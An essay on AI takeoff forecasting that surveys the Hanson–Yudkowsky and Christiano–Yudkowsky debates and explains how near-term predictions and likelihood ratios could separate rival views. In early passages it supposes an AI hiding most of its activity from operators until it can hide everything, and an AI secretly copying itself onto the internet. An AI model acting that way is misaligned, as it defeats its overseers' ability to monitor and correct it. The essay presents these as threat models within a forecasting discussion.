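# Near-term predictions that could separate rival long-run views of AI

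## The two long-run views, and what makes a prediction separate them

Researchers who study the long-run future of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. People with the fast-takeoff view expect this passage to take months or a few years, with little warning from ordinary trends. People with the gradual-progress view expect AI's capabilities, or at least its effects, to grow along continuous trends. Each position is a long-run view, or worldview, meaning a connected set of assumptions about how AI will develop and affect society over decades.

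The argument has been public since 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, debated it on a blog, and it remains unresolved. In *Import AI 458*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argued that people cannot treat AI as what his opponents call a "normal technology" if it advances as far as he expects (Clark, 2026). Several times since 2008, people on both sides have looked for predictions about the next few years that they disagreed on, hoping that events would show who was closer to the truth.

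### Two accounts of what is coming

Yudkowsky set out the fast-takeoff view in September 2021, in running comments on an essay by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a more gradual takeoff (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky mainly expected economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until, quite suddenly, an AI killed everyone.

Christiano had argued that a slightly worse AI will come before an incredibly intelligent one, and that the slightly worse one would already transform the world almost as much. Yudkowsky agreed that there would be a precursor, just as a nearly critical nuclear pile existed an hour before the first critical one. But he denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, added little to earlier methods and still broke the trend in playing strength. Thresholds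 in the surrounding world also matter. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference while bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time.

Yudkowsky's remaining argument concerned recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which are then better at doing that research. He sketched a system that starts as a tentative helper inside a laboratory and, a few generations later, is running a hidden copy of itself elsewhere on the internet. He warned readers that his view does not rest on this one story, so refuting the story would not refute the view.

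Yudkowsky and Christiano argued at length about chimpanzees, whose brains closely resemble human brains but who have had far less effect on the planet. Yudkowsky thinks this shows that a small change in design can unlock many abilities at once. Christiano answered that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI developers constantly select for usefulness, which leaves fewer sudden gains to be found. On self-improvement, Christiano replied that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

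Christiano's gradualism is relative. He expects AI to transform the world after a visible build-up, which he would measure by how quickly world output doubles. According to Astral Codex Ten, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its economic and social effects to take decades. They distinguish four stages: the invention of new AI methods, the building of products, adoption by individuals and firms, and slow diffusion through society. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can proceed. Electric dynamos had little effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station,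 because factory owners first had to redesign whole factories. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, because safety concerns limit how fast developers can gather experience on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

They hold that this argument survives even if progress in AI methods speeds up without limit. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they told readers not to adopt their view because a new model disappoints, or abandon it because of a breakthrough. But in a footnote they concede that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement.

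A few more years of ordinary economic growth would do almost nothing to separate Yudkowsky's position from Narayanan and Kapoor's, the two that lie furthest apart. Yudkowsky expects ordinary growth until an AI catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect it because AI diffuses slowly. Christiano expects a conspicuous acceleration first, so those years would count somewhat against his view if the acceleration was due by then.

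### Timing, abruptness and danger

People debating the future of AI often conflate three questions: when powerful AI will arrive, how abruptly it will arrive, and how dangerous it will be. Settling a bet on one may provide no evidence about the others.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, separated timing from abruptness in a post for Planned Obsolescence. She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year would then bring. On a classic fast-takeoff view, AI improves itself to unfathomable levels within months and then produces, in months or even days, technologies that would have taken people centuries. On what she calls a slow view, AI must automate the physical side of its own production before the feedback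 loop closes, so progress builds more gradually, although the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. She suspects that many sceptics expect research to go modestly faster or merely to avoid stagnation. People in all of these groups could agree on 2028, so a bet on the date would not separate them.

Cotra adds that people who expect a slower takeoff will probably also expect full automation of science to come later, so an early date would still be weak evidence about takeoff speed. In her experience, people who forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) within a year or two also tend to use a less demanding definition of it, which makes the passage from AGI to superintelligence look longer.

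Writers also use "slow" and "fast" differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definitions AI Impacts reproduces, defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days. Cotra's slow takeoff is moderate on that scale, and so is much of what people now call fast. AI Impacts also points out that the criteria for whether takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous. Some writers have tried to operationalise the idea, which means restating vague claims so that outsiders can later agree whether they came true. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, for example, measures the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them.

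The speed of takeoff affects how dangerous AI is mainly by changing how much warning people get. If takeoff is slow, people can see trouble coming, test weaker systems and involve governments. If it is fast, the technical safety work has to be ready beforehand. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* finds that a slow takeoff is more likely to end well overall, but is not unambiguously safer. Narayanan and Kapoor separate speed from danger more sharply. Their economic argument is that better capabilities will not remove the barriers to diffusion, and their safety argument is that people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment, the problem of making a system's aims match its makers' intentions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they say that a reader can coherently accept either argument without the other.

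Their opponents' rebuttal has the same divisions. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also produced the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses. Two of them, that diffusion is slow and that progress has speed limits, are about pace. Another, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, is about what AI could become. The rest are about which risks deserve preparation and whether control is enough. Evidence of rapid diffusion would weaken only some of these theses.

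### Why ask about the next few years

A forecast about the 2040s can't be scored until the 2040s, which is too late for anyone who has to choose a policy now. If Yudkowsky's forecast came true, by his account nobody would be alive to score it. Yet the choice between the views affects what people should do today. Astral Codex Ten argues that the slower the takeoff someone expects, the more sense it makes to build the capacity to steer governments and companies, and the less to perfect every technical detail in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that the two views can call for conflicting policies. They say that encouraging open AI models makes society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control.

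Confidence is a poor guide to which long-run view is right. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred such days she knows how reliable her 70% forecasts are. Nobody can check their confidence about AI takeoff this way, because nobody has observed one. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about estimates of AI risk. They say a well-grounded probability comes either from a class of similar past events, as in car insurance, or from a precise model, as in poker. AI risk has neither, and people's estimates of it often differ by orders of magnitude. Historical analogies have not settled the matter either, since each side could answer the other's with its own. Christiano could point to chess engines and the Industrial Revolution, and Yudkowsky to nuclear weapons and the Wright brothers.

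Near-term predictions could provide some early feedback on the long-run views, but how much is disputed. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor think that observation is unlikely to resolve the differences between the camps. But they also compare the risk of catastrophic misalignment to the risk from the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until further measurements settled the question. If the comparison holds, some observations about AI should favor one side or the other, and the difficulty is identifying them in advance.

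### Discriminating predictions and usable questions

A discriminating prediction is a checkable claim whose probability is clearly different under two views. The likelihood ratio measures how much the result should move an observer. It is the probability that one view gave to what happened, divided by the probability that the other view gave to it, and the observer multiplies her earlier odds by it:

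odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Suppose an event has a probability of 60% under view A and 20% under view B. If it happens, the odds on A triple, because 60/20 is 3. If it does not, the odds on A halve, because the probabilities of it not happening are 40% under A and 80% under B. An observer who began undecided would end at 75% for A if the event happened and about 33% if it did not. Forecasters sometimes measure such shifts in bits, where one bit of evidence doubles the odds between two views. Here, the event provides about 1.6 bits in favour of A if it happens, and one bit in favour of B if it does not.

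The arithmetic needs probabilities stated in advance. Yudkowsky and Christiano are comfortable with such numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor tried to make predictions that would show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology, but they did not try to quantify them and say they put less weight on probability forecasting. When one side gives no number, an outsider has to guess what its view implies, and its holders can reasonably reject the guess.

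A usable question needs an outcome whose probability differs between the two views, a date that leaves time to act on the answer, terms that outsiders can judge, and a link to the long-run dispute rather than to a side issue. Striking events often have similar probabilities under both views. If a new record on some test has a 90% chance under one view and 85% under the other, setting the record multiplies the odds of the first view against the second by only about 1.06. Takeoff itself is unsuitable as the outcome because waiting for it would not leave time to act.

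It is harder than it looks to word a prediction so that outsiders can judge it. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Before this prediction could resolve, meaning be settled as yes or no under its written terms, the parties would have to agree on how much training the people get, which tools they may use and what margin is meaningful. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge some of this, saying they were unsure how much slack to allow for well-known minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration.

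Defining a question's terms strictly can also disconnect it from the dispute. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question on "human-machine intelligence parity", defined by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave a 95% chance of parity by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that this number means little, because exam results do not even show whether AI will replace professional workers. A fast-takeoff believer and a gradualist could both give 95% and still disagree about everything else. Asking whether anyone has built AGI would be much closer to the dispute, but in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people would necessarily know the answer even after the fact.

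## Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008–2017: disputes over evidence after the event

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with UberTool, an imaginary company that owns a set of tools useful for improving one another. It keeps improving them, without sharing the best improvements, until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would make such a plan believable, and described the real project he thought had come closest to it. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team developed hypertext and the mouse, and in 1968 showed them to a thousand computer professionals. But the team never got far ahead of everyone else. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thought this was because an effective tool requires thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually accumulate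 across a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky expected a small team to combine some deep insights of its own with published research and build an AI that could reprogram itself, after which its abilities would rapidly surpass everyone else's. He and Hanson called this "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts from their dispute and later material, including the transcript of a live debate in 2011.

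Both men expected an economy with machine intelligence to grow much faster than today's. They disagreed about whether one project could outgrow the rest of the world or many firms would advance together by trading with and copying each other. Hanson expected the latter, so he was a gradualist mainly about how large a lead any one project could gain.

They also had trouble agreeing on the size of the event they were arguing about. In December 2008 Hanson took Yudkowsky to mean that an AI would grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in roughly a week. Yudkowsky answered that this didn't sound right. He expected some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before it had advanced nanotechnology, and further improvement after that. The next day he wrote that even a foom lasting two years would be fast enough for his argument.

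### What they said that could be checked

The 2011 debate took place at Jane Street, a trading firm. Hanson remembered the motion as being that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger fraction of the world than the first movers in farming or industry had. This is clearer than most statements of the dispute, but nobody could judge it until after an intelligence explosion. The audience voted before and after the debate, which measures persuasion rather than accuracy. Hanson told the audience that he and Yudkowsky differed only over the probability of a local explosion, which he called "a small chance". Neither man gave a number or offered a bet in his opening statement, or in the posts that began the exchange in 2008.

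Hanson and Yudkowsky did make claims about how AI research would develop in the meantime. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review, collects these claims from the book. The reviewer asked which man's readers would have been more surprised by the following 15 years, which amounts to estimating a likelihood ratio without numbers.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Whom the review favours |
|---|---|---|---|
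| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| Will programmed AI come before digital copies of human brains? | Slightly more likely not | Probably | Yudkowsky, weakly |
| Will AI systems be able to share what they have learned? | Yes, as designs standardise | Only with difficulty | Hanson |
| Will one project's improvements help others? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson |
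| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Can a good design do without accumulated human knowledge? | Mostly not | Largely | Neither |

The record most clearly favors Hanson on computing power. Yudkowsky had estimated that a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out that the computing power spent on machine learning then doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020, and that better performance nearly always depended on this increase. The record on sharing also favors Hanson. Given the variety of AI designs in 2008, Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay within the project that made them. Researchers instead converged on neural networks, and largely on a single type, the transformer, so an improvement made in one project is often useful in many others.

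The reviewer thought Hanson had done a little better overall, but said that someone who gave Cyc enough weight could call it a draw. This verdict depends on the reviewer having understood both men's predictions correctly. One reader, who admitted to only skimming the review, commented that the reviewer seemed to interpret Hanson's predictions in ways Hanson would not have accepted.

Even if the verdicts are right, they concern only the conditions for a foom. Shared designs and a heavy need for hardware make it harder for a team in a basement to overtake the rest of the world, but they don't rule out a fast takeoff by a large company with plenty of hardware. Astral Codex Ten points out that Hanson's position has become less relevant because he expected AI to start as uploaded human brains, and that Christiano has since replaced him as the leading gradualist.

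### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero on 18 October 2017, according to *Truth From Zero?* (2017). Earlier versions of AlphaGo had learned partly from games between human experts, but AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself and reached a superhuman level in three days. It was the strongest version yet and also simpler, with one neural network in place of the previous two.

Within days, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) claimed the result as "an element of evidence" for his side, for three reasons. First, as he recalled the debate, Hanson had said that a system's architecture, or basic design, mattered less than its accumulated knowledge. AlphaGo Zero had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better without it. Second, Hanson expected AI developers to depend on components from many specialised companies, but DeepMind had needed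 very few. Third, in about two years Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human player, without recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky argued that progress could therefore be very fast even before AI began to improve itself.

Hanson replied that he learned very little from the result. He had asked whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy, and Go is one task. Computer science, he said, already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. AlphaGo Zero was built from another such tool, and he expected more to follow. But programmers solve most problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, and in those large systems the details matter more than the architecture. He doubted that any "last"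 simple tool would let its inventors take over.

Both men had stated their general positions before AlphaGo. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky had said that architecture was what let humans outcompete other animals. Hanson had said that people with somewhat better mental architecture, isolated in a forest, would still lose to ordinary people with the knowledge of a whole civilisation behind them. But neither Yudkowsky's post nor Hanson's reply cites an earlier forecast about Go or offers a wager. Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He said this was because reality had turned out to be more extreme than his own position, in the direction away from Hanson's.

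This is a legitimate argument, because an event can surprise both sides and still favour one of them. Suppose such a result had a 10% chance on Yudkowsky's view and a 2% chance on Hanson's. It would then multiply the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's view by five. If it had an 8% chance on Hanson's view, it would multiply them by only 1.25. Yudkowsky wrote as though the first case was roughly right, and Hanson as though the second was. Without probabilities from before October 2017, an outsider can't tell who was describing his earlier view accurately.

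In a later discussion, Yudkowsky said he had pointed out to Hanson during the foom debate that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", and can design cars anyway. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that a search of the book of the debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" did not find this argument, though Yudkowsky may have made it elsewhere. In the book, he made similar claims about how general a human-level AI would be, but did not clearly make the claim about simple designs that he later took credit for.

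Hanson also objected to treating single events as evidence. After a large terrorist attack, he said, people can reasonably argue that the attack is weak evidence of a rising rate of attacks. But then each day without an attack is weak evidence of a falling rate, and over the whole period the evidence may cancel out. Similarly, someone who counts each breakthrough in AI must also count the months without one. The objection is sound, but it works against Hanson too, because he had not said how many breakthroughs of this kind he expected in a decade. Without that number, he could treat each new one as just another tool.

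Both men suggested what to look for next. Yudkowsky thought Hanson now had to assume that the wider world, unlike Go, contains facts that even a very fast AI can't learn quickly, and he proposed writing that assumption down. In *How Different AGI Software*, apparently written after an earlier Go result that Yudkowsky had also claimed as support, Hanson had proposed a test using a formal dataset of software projects and innovations. If some kinds of AI software showed unusually large jumps across an unusually wide range of economic uses, people could use the statistics to estimate the chance of a local foom. In the discussion of AlphaGo Zero, Hanson also agreed with a reader that long-run data on AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex would be among the most relevant evidence.

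These suggestions were better than arguing over one program, but neither man said how large a jump, or how little complexity, would change his mind. Complexity is also hard to measure. Another reader asked whether a neural network with millions of adjustable parts counts as simple because its design is short, or complex because its trained state is long. Two months after AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind described AlphaZero, which applied the same approach to chess and shogi as well as Go. This made the method more general than a Go program, but all three are two-player board games, so Hanson could still call it a narrow tool.

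Large language models later prompted the same argument. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, commented on a forum copy of Yudkowsky's post that much of it could also be said of OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, because a simple, standard design with a lot of computing power had beaten more specialised methods. The reviewer writing in 2023 drew nearly the opposite lesson from GPT-4. Its developers had trained it on a significant fraction of everything people have written, which suggests that accumulated human knowledge matters a great deal, as Hanson had said. Both observations are accurate. A forecast made in 2008 could have separated the two claims, for example by giving one probability that the most general AI of 2023 would have a simple design and another that it would need vast amounts of human text. Without one, each side could cite whichever feature of the same systems supported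 its view. Christiano, too, told Yudkowsky in 2021 that he was overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo had been.

### The least impressive feat

Yudkowsky explained some of this difficulty in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an essay from the same month as the AlphaGo Zero dispute. He argued that a fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave a building because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected no equivalent for AGI, because people can dispute any sign that comes before it. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned something about progress in AI, but also that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. Yudkowsky believed AlphaGo was more significant because its methods were more general. But he accepted that people could say that Go, too, was easier than they had thought, and that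 nobody knew whether a computer Go champion reliably meant AGI within ten years.

The essay also describes Yudkowsky's attempt to get predictions before the event. At a conference, most members of a panel of prominent AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One said that a robot would not be able to put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other chose Winograd schemas, sentences containing a pronoun that a reader needs common sense to interpret. AI systems were then getting 50% to 60% of them right, and the panellist was confident that they would not reach 80% or 90% in the next two years, whatever techniques people used.

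According to the essay, an unexpected advance on Winograd schemas came within a few months. Yudkowsky cites a paper, submitted at most 44 days after the conference, that reported scores of up to 70%. That was below 80%, so the forecast had not failed when he published the essay, and it had about a year left. He reported no result for the dishwasher.

Yudkowsky thought the panellists' silence mattered more than their answers. If researchers know enough to say what AI won't do in ten years, he argued, they should have some two-year predictions ready. The argument is strong against anyone who claims to foresee AI progress in detail, but someone can reasonably be unsure about individual feats and still think that AGI requires many more of them than researchers could achieve in two years. The panellists also had a practical reason to be careful. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was in the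 room, and Yudkowsky says they knew that if they named something too easy, Hassabis would have DeepMind do it.

The question is also better for showing that a sceptic was wrong than for comparing two views. Yudkowsky did not say how likely he thought either feat was. Suppose the panellist gave a 5% chance that AI would reach 80% on Winograd schemas in time, and Yudkowsky would have given 20%. Success would have multiplied the odds in Yudkowsky's favour by four, while failure would have multiplied the odds in the panellist's favour by only about 1.2. Either result would have been evidence mostly about how soon AI would become capable. It would have given little evidence about whether a small project could then pull far ahead of the world, which Hanson and Yudkowsky had been arguing about since 2008.

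## Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021: the search for a bet

Christiano wanted to agree on what would count as evidence before it arrived. On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky spent several hours in a chat channel criticising Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano joined late in the evening. He said that Yudkowsky's views, to the extent that they implied anything about 2015 to 2020, had been more wrong than right, and that he would happily put bets about 2025 on the record. The two talked until after midnight without agreeing on a bet. They tried again with Cotra over several days later that month, and then in written comments after the first transcript appeared in November.

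### Bets on economic growth

*Takeoff Speeds* already contained a test. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. Christiano put the current rate at 3% to 4%, which doubles output in about 20 years. So he was predicting that the economy would spend years growing about five times as fast as it does now before output first doubled within a year.

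Yudkowsky said he was happy to argue the opposite, that no four-year doubling would come first, if an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as a one-year doubling. So they had found a claim that they gave very different probabilities and that outsiders could judge from published statistics. But it would resolve too late. If Christiano is right, it would resolve at the end of a four-year boom, when AI had already obviously transformed much of the economy, and if Yudkowsky is right, it would resolve only when everyone was dead. The test also has no deadline, so years of ordinary growth can't refute Christiano.

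Christiano then suggested a single year of 10% growth before any catastrophe. He thought this very likely, but admitted that it might also come too late to help. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a year in which the economy was merely recovering from a pandemic. If AI had clearly caused the growth, he said, he would readily agree that it looked like the start of Christiano's forecast. But his own view did not rule out such growth, because ordinary machine learning might be useful in enough industries to produce it. Christiano also noticed that Yudkowsky could not win this bet until the world ended. The person betting against a catastrophe can get round this by paying in advance, but the two men left the problem for later.

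Christiano later gave a 25% chance to four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. Such growth would compound to at least 46%, well short of a doubling, so this condition is easier to meet than his original one. Its occurrence would still be much stronger evidence than its absence. If Yudkowsky had given it a 2% chance, for example, its occurrence would shift the odds towards Christiano by a factor of 12.5, while reaching 2045 without it would shift them towards Yudkowsky by a factor of only 1.3.

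The deeper problem with economic measures was that Yudkowsky did not expect AI to affect them noticeably. He thought regulation stopped most technology from having much effect on output, and that only an AI powerful enough to bypass governments would escape this. He gave the example of housing, where the law already forbids much of the building that would make countries richer. Christiano answered that factories, solar panels, robots and semiconductors could all improve, and that it was unlikely that every country would refuse such improvements. He thought this might supply some shorter-term predictions. Yudkowsky countered that every developed country rejects open borders.

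Christiano had assumed that if someone could come out of nowhere with an AI that ends the world, other people should also be coming out of nowhere with AI products worth $100 billion a year. By the end of the evening he understood that Yudkowsky expected the world-ending AI but not the products. This removed most of the easy bets, because money was the only general measure they had of how much an AI system mattered.

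### Smooth or jumpy progress

They came closest to a revenue bet over Codex, OpenAI's code-writing program, released that summer. Christiano expected its revenue to climb quickly to some level below $10 million a year and then double every year. He thought Yudkowsky's position amounted to "anything could happen", in which case Yudkowsky should be a little surprised each time the boring thing happened. Yudkowsky agreed that he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or took a massive leap within two. He said he might be talked into betting on "literally anything else" against Christiano's curve.

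Christiano did not want that bet. He was no more surprised than Yudkowsky when a product failed, and only big jumps in value would count against him. Yudkowsky then proposed ignoring stagnation. Christiano would win if income followed a smooth exponential, and Yudkowsky would win if it was jumpier. But neither man defined "jumpier", and both saw ways the bet would be unfair to Yudkowsky. Programmers might take years to adopt even a suddenly improved tool, which would smooth its income. Competition might also hold a company's earnings far below the value of what it made.

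In the November comments, Christiano proposed a definition of smoothness that an outsider could check against revenue figures. He guessed that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year, and predicted that most of its future growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, would come in years when its value less than tripled. Yudkowsky said that his model allowed large jumps in how many people used machine translation, but that he was much less clear whether anyone could charge high prices for it. He asked whether Christiano also expected the number of users to grow gradually. Christiano did, but he thought users were harder to count than revenue. Yudkowsky did not give a probability before the exchange ended.

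They had more success when they turned from money to research. On 24 September Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever innovation helped more than spending four times as much on computing power. Yudkowsky thought he would probably win a bet on that, and asked about the transformer, which Google researchers had introduced in 2017. Both men read the original paper as showing that transformers could match earlier translation systems with about 100 times less computing power for English to German, and about 10 times less for English to French. Christiano accepted that this was evidence against his view, but he expected such large gains to become rarer as more people worked on each problem. Yudkowsky expected more of them than Christiano did.

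This was a real disagreement about the near future, so they tested it on an imaginary case in which DeepMind releases a translation program in 2023. The program translates nearly as well as a person and matches the previous record with a twelfth of the training compute. Christiano wanted to know how good Google's own system was by then, and whether the new program's market was large compared with its research costs. He also wanted to know how many people had worked on the problem before, because a large team can easily make big gains in a neglected field. Yudkowsky doubted that a company would publish the training figures for an expensive model.

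Christiano did say it would be a significant strike against him if DeepMind beat Google Brain, another research group at the same parent company, by a factor of ten in computing power on translation within the next year. Yudkowsky gave no probability for this, so nobody can say how much the outcome should have counted when the year passed. The terms would also have needed a lot of work. A reader who went back to the transformer paper found that its data could support anything from no gain in efficiency to a gain of more than 300 times, depending on the calculation, with a large gap between the French and German results. People betting on a future gain would therefore need to agree first on how to measure it.

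Cotra proposed that Christiano and Yudkowsky choose many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI performance, and bet on whether more than a certain number of trends would break upwards within two or three years. Yudkowsky worried about how Christiano would define a break. He also predicted that they would both look up each trend and forecast that it would continue. For example, he believed that AI was taking less and less time to go from roughly human performance at a task to far better than human. He thought of this as his trend, but Christiano could extrapolate it equally well once it was visible in the data. Yudkowsky also expected benchmarks to stay on trend partly because developers aim at them, even if the scores stop reflecting what people care about.

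The same issue came up in the comments about GPT-3. Matthew Barnett, who writes forecasting questions about AI, posted a chart of how well successive models predicted the next word in a standard collection of text. GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that GPT-3 had impressed people because it could pick up a new task from a few examples, not because of that score, and that nobody had predicted this ability from the trend. Yudkowsky agreed with Branwen, but conceded that such milestones are hard to bet on because they are hard to define in advance. Christiano answered that he was willing to forecast money, jobs or any benchmark, and that Yudkowsky should name anything else he cared about.

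Branwen is right that nobody can tell from a smooth curve when a particular ability will appear. This makes forecasting hard for both sides, but they can still list some abilities and give a probability for each.

### Signs of living in one world or the other

Yudkowsky thought he and Christiano were rushing into formal bets. He suggested they start from their pictures of the final days and work backwards, asking which events would feel more like living in one man's world than the other's. He gave some examples that would favour Christiano. If a company invested more than $50 billion in a single model, he would feel he was living at least a little in Christiano's world. A $10 trillion investment would be a much stronger sign, as would ordinary, fairly good programmers earning $20 million a year. His own view allowed for all of these, but he thought Christiano's predicted them more narrowly.

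As he noted, these events could only help Christiano, who had not said they would happen soon. Yudkowsky therefore looked for an event that could help his own side, and suggested a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that this would come before sustained world economic growth of 7% a year, and guessed that Yudkowsky might put it above 90%. But Yudkowsky was confident only that the growth would not happen. He was not sure that the proof had even a 50% chance of coming before the world ended. He also worried that growth might reach 7% for reasons unrelated to AI. The next day Christiano added that he would not find an early proof very surprising, since he expected 7% growth to come fairly late.

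Christiano also said he would start to believe Yudkowsky if AI could run a factory that built other factories but had little effect on the economy, or if AI could fully replace programmers while total investment in improving it was still small. These signs are clearer than most of the candidates, but both describe AI so advanced that there might be little time left to act on the answer.

They considered other possibilities more briefly.

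| Candidate | Raised by | Why it led to no bet |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment and revenue reach trillions of dollars a year before takeoff | Christiano | Yudkowsky said his model more or less prohibited this, but he wanted something earlier |
| Nvidia, which makes AI chips, loses ground to other companies exposed to AI | Christiano | Yudkowsky had no opposing forecast |
| Romantic chatbots earn $1 billion a year before AI can drive freely on public roads | Yudkowsky | They did not settle what driving freely meant |
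| Doubling computing hardware saves three months of progress (Yudkowsky) or about a year (Christiano) | Both | The talk moved on to the evolution of brains |
| Systems like GPT-3 stop improving until someone finds a new design | Yudkowsky | He would not say which new designs would count |
| Christiano bets against the forecasts in a Metaculus tournament on AI | Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined the discussion | Yudkowsky thought it was too soon for formal bets |

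Christiano's Nvidia forecast had no date, but it proved badly wrong over the next few years, when Nvidia became one of the most valuable companies in the world. This should lower people's opinion of his judgement about the chip market. Yudkowsky deserves no credit, because he had declined to predict otherwise. Christiano had warned him at the time that he could not claim afterwards to have been right.

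In the discussion of 21 September, which he, Christiano and Cotra later published, Yudkowsky said he would rather not tell people which ideas for new designs looked promising, because he did not want anyone to find the next important one. That is reasonable for someone who believes that AI research may kill everyone, but it means an outsider can't check whether he had any such ideas.

### Two forecasters, one straight line

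In the November comments Yudkowsky offered an explanation for all this. He expected business as usual until the world starts to end sharply, while Christiano expected smooth growth to continue until it ends the world smoothly. Both also knew about superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-term world events, who often start from the existing trend. So if asked about the next few years, both would extend the same trend. Yudkowsky added that they cared about different things. For instance, he had never tried to become an expert on how much money people invested in Intel.

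Christiano had said something similar in September. He thought he and Yudkowsky both predicted that AI would develop much like other technology in the near term, and that each then followed the process to what he saw as its natural end. Christiano expected AI to develop like computers, aeroplanes, solar panels and almost everything else, and he thought Yudkowsky was predicting something like nuclear weapons.

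But Christiano doubted that they agreed about the near future as completely as this suggests. He kept noticing things that seemed to support Yudkowsky's view, such as machine-learning papers reporting surprisingly large effects, and more things that seemed to count against it. Since hindsight might be distorting his judgement, he wanted to make bets in advance. He offered to bet on any topic Yudkowsky chose in AI, science or technology.

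Christiano would make his predictions by extrapolating trends, which he thought had an extraordinarily good record compared with other kinds of forecasting. Yudkowsky had already said that he would bet against any prediction of Christiano's that sounded narrow, unless it was only that a graph would stay on trend for three more years. Christiano's broad offer therefore included very little that Yudkowsky wanted to bet against.

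Christiano also described how they could learn from small disagreements, which don't require either man to be confident about any single event. Suppose Yudkowsky gives each of five surprising developments a 20% chance, Christiano gives each 5%, and the developments are independent. The chance that none happens is 77% on Christiano's numbers and 33% on Yudkowsky's, so that result would multiply the odds in Christiano's favour by about 2.4. If exactly one happens, the odds shift towards Yudkowsky by a factor of about two.

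Yudkowsky would have preferred Christiano to publish his own view of the next five years. If nobody disagreed with it, Christiano could still take the credit when it came true. Christiano thought a list of his forecasts would be of little use by itself. If he called 20 developments unlikely and two happened, he could not tell whether to give Yudkowsky more attention without knowing what Yudkowsky had expected.

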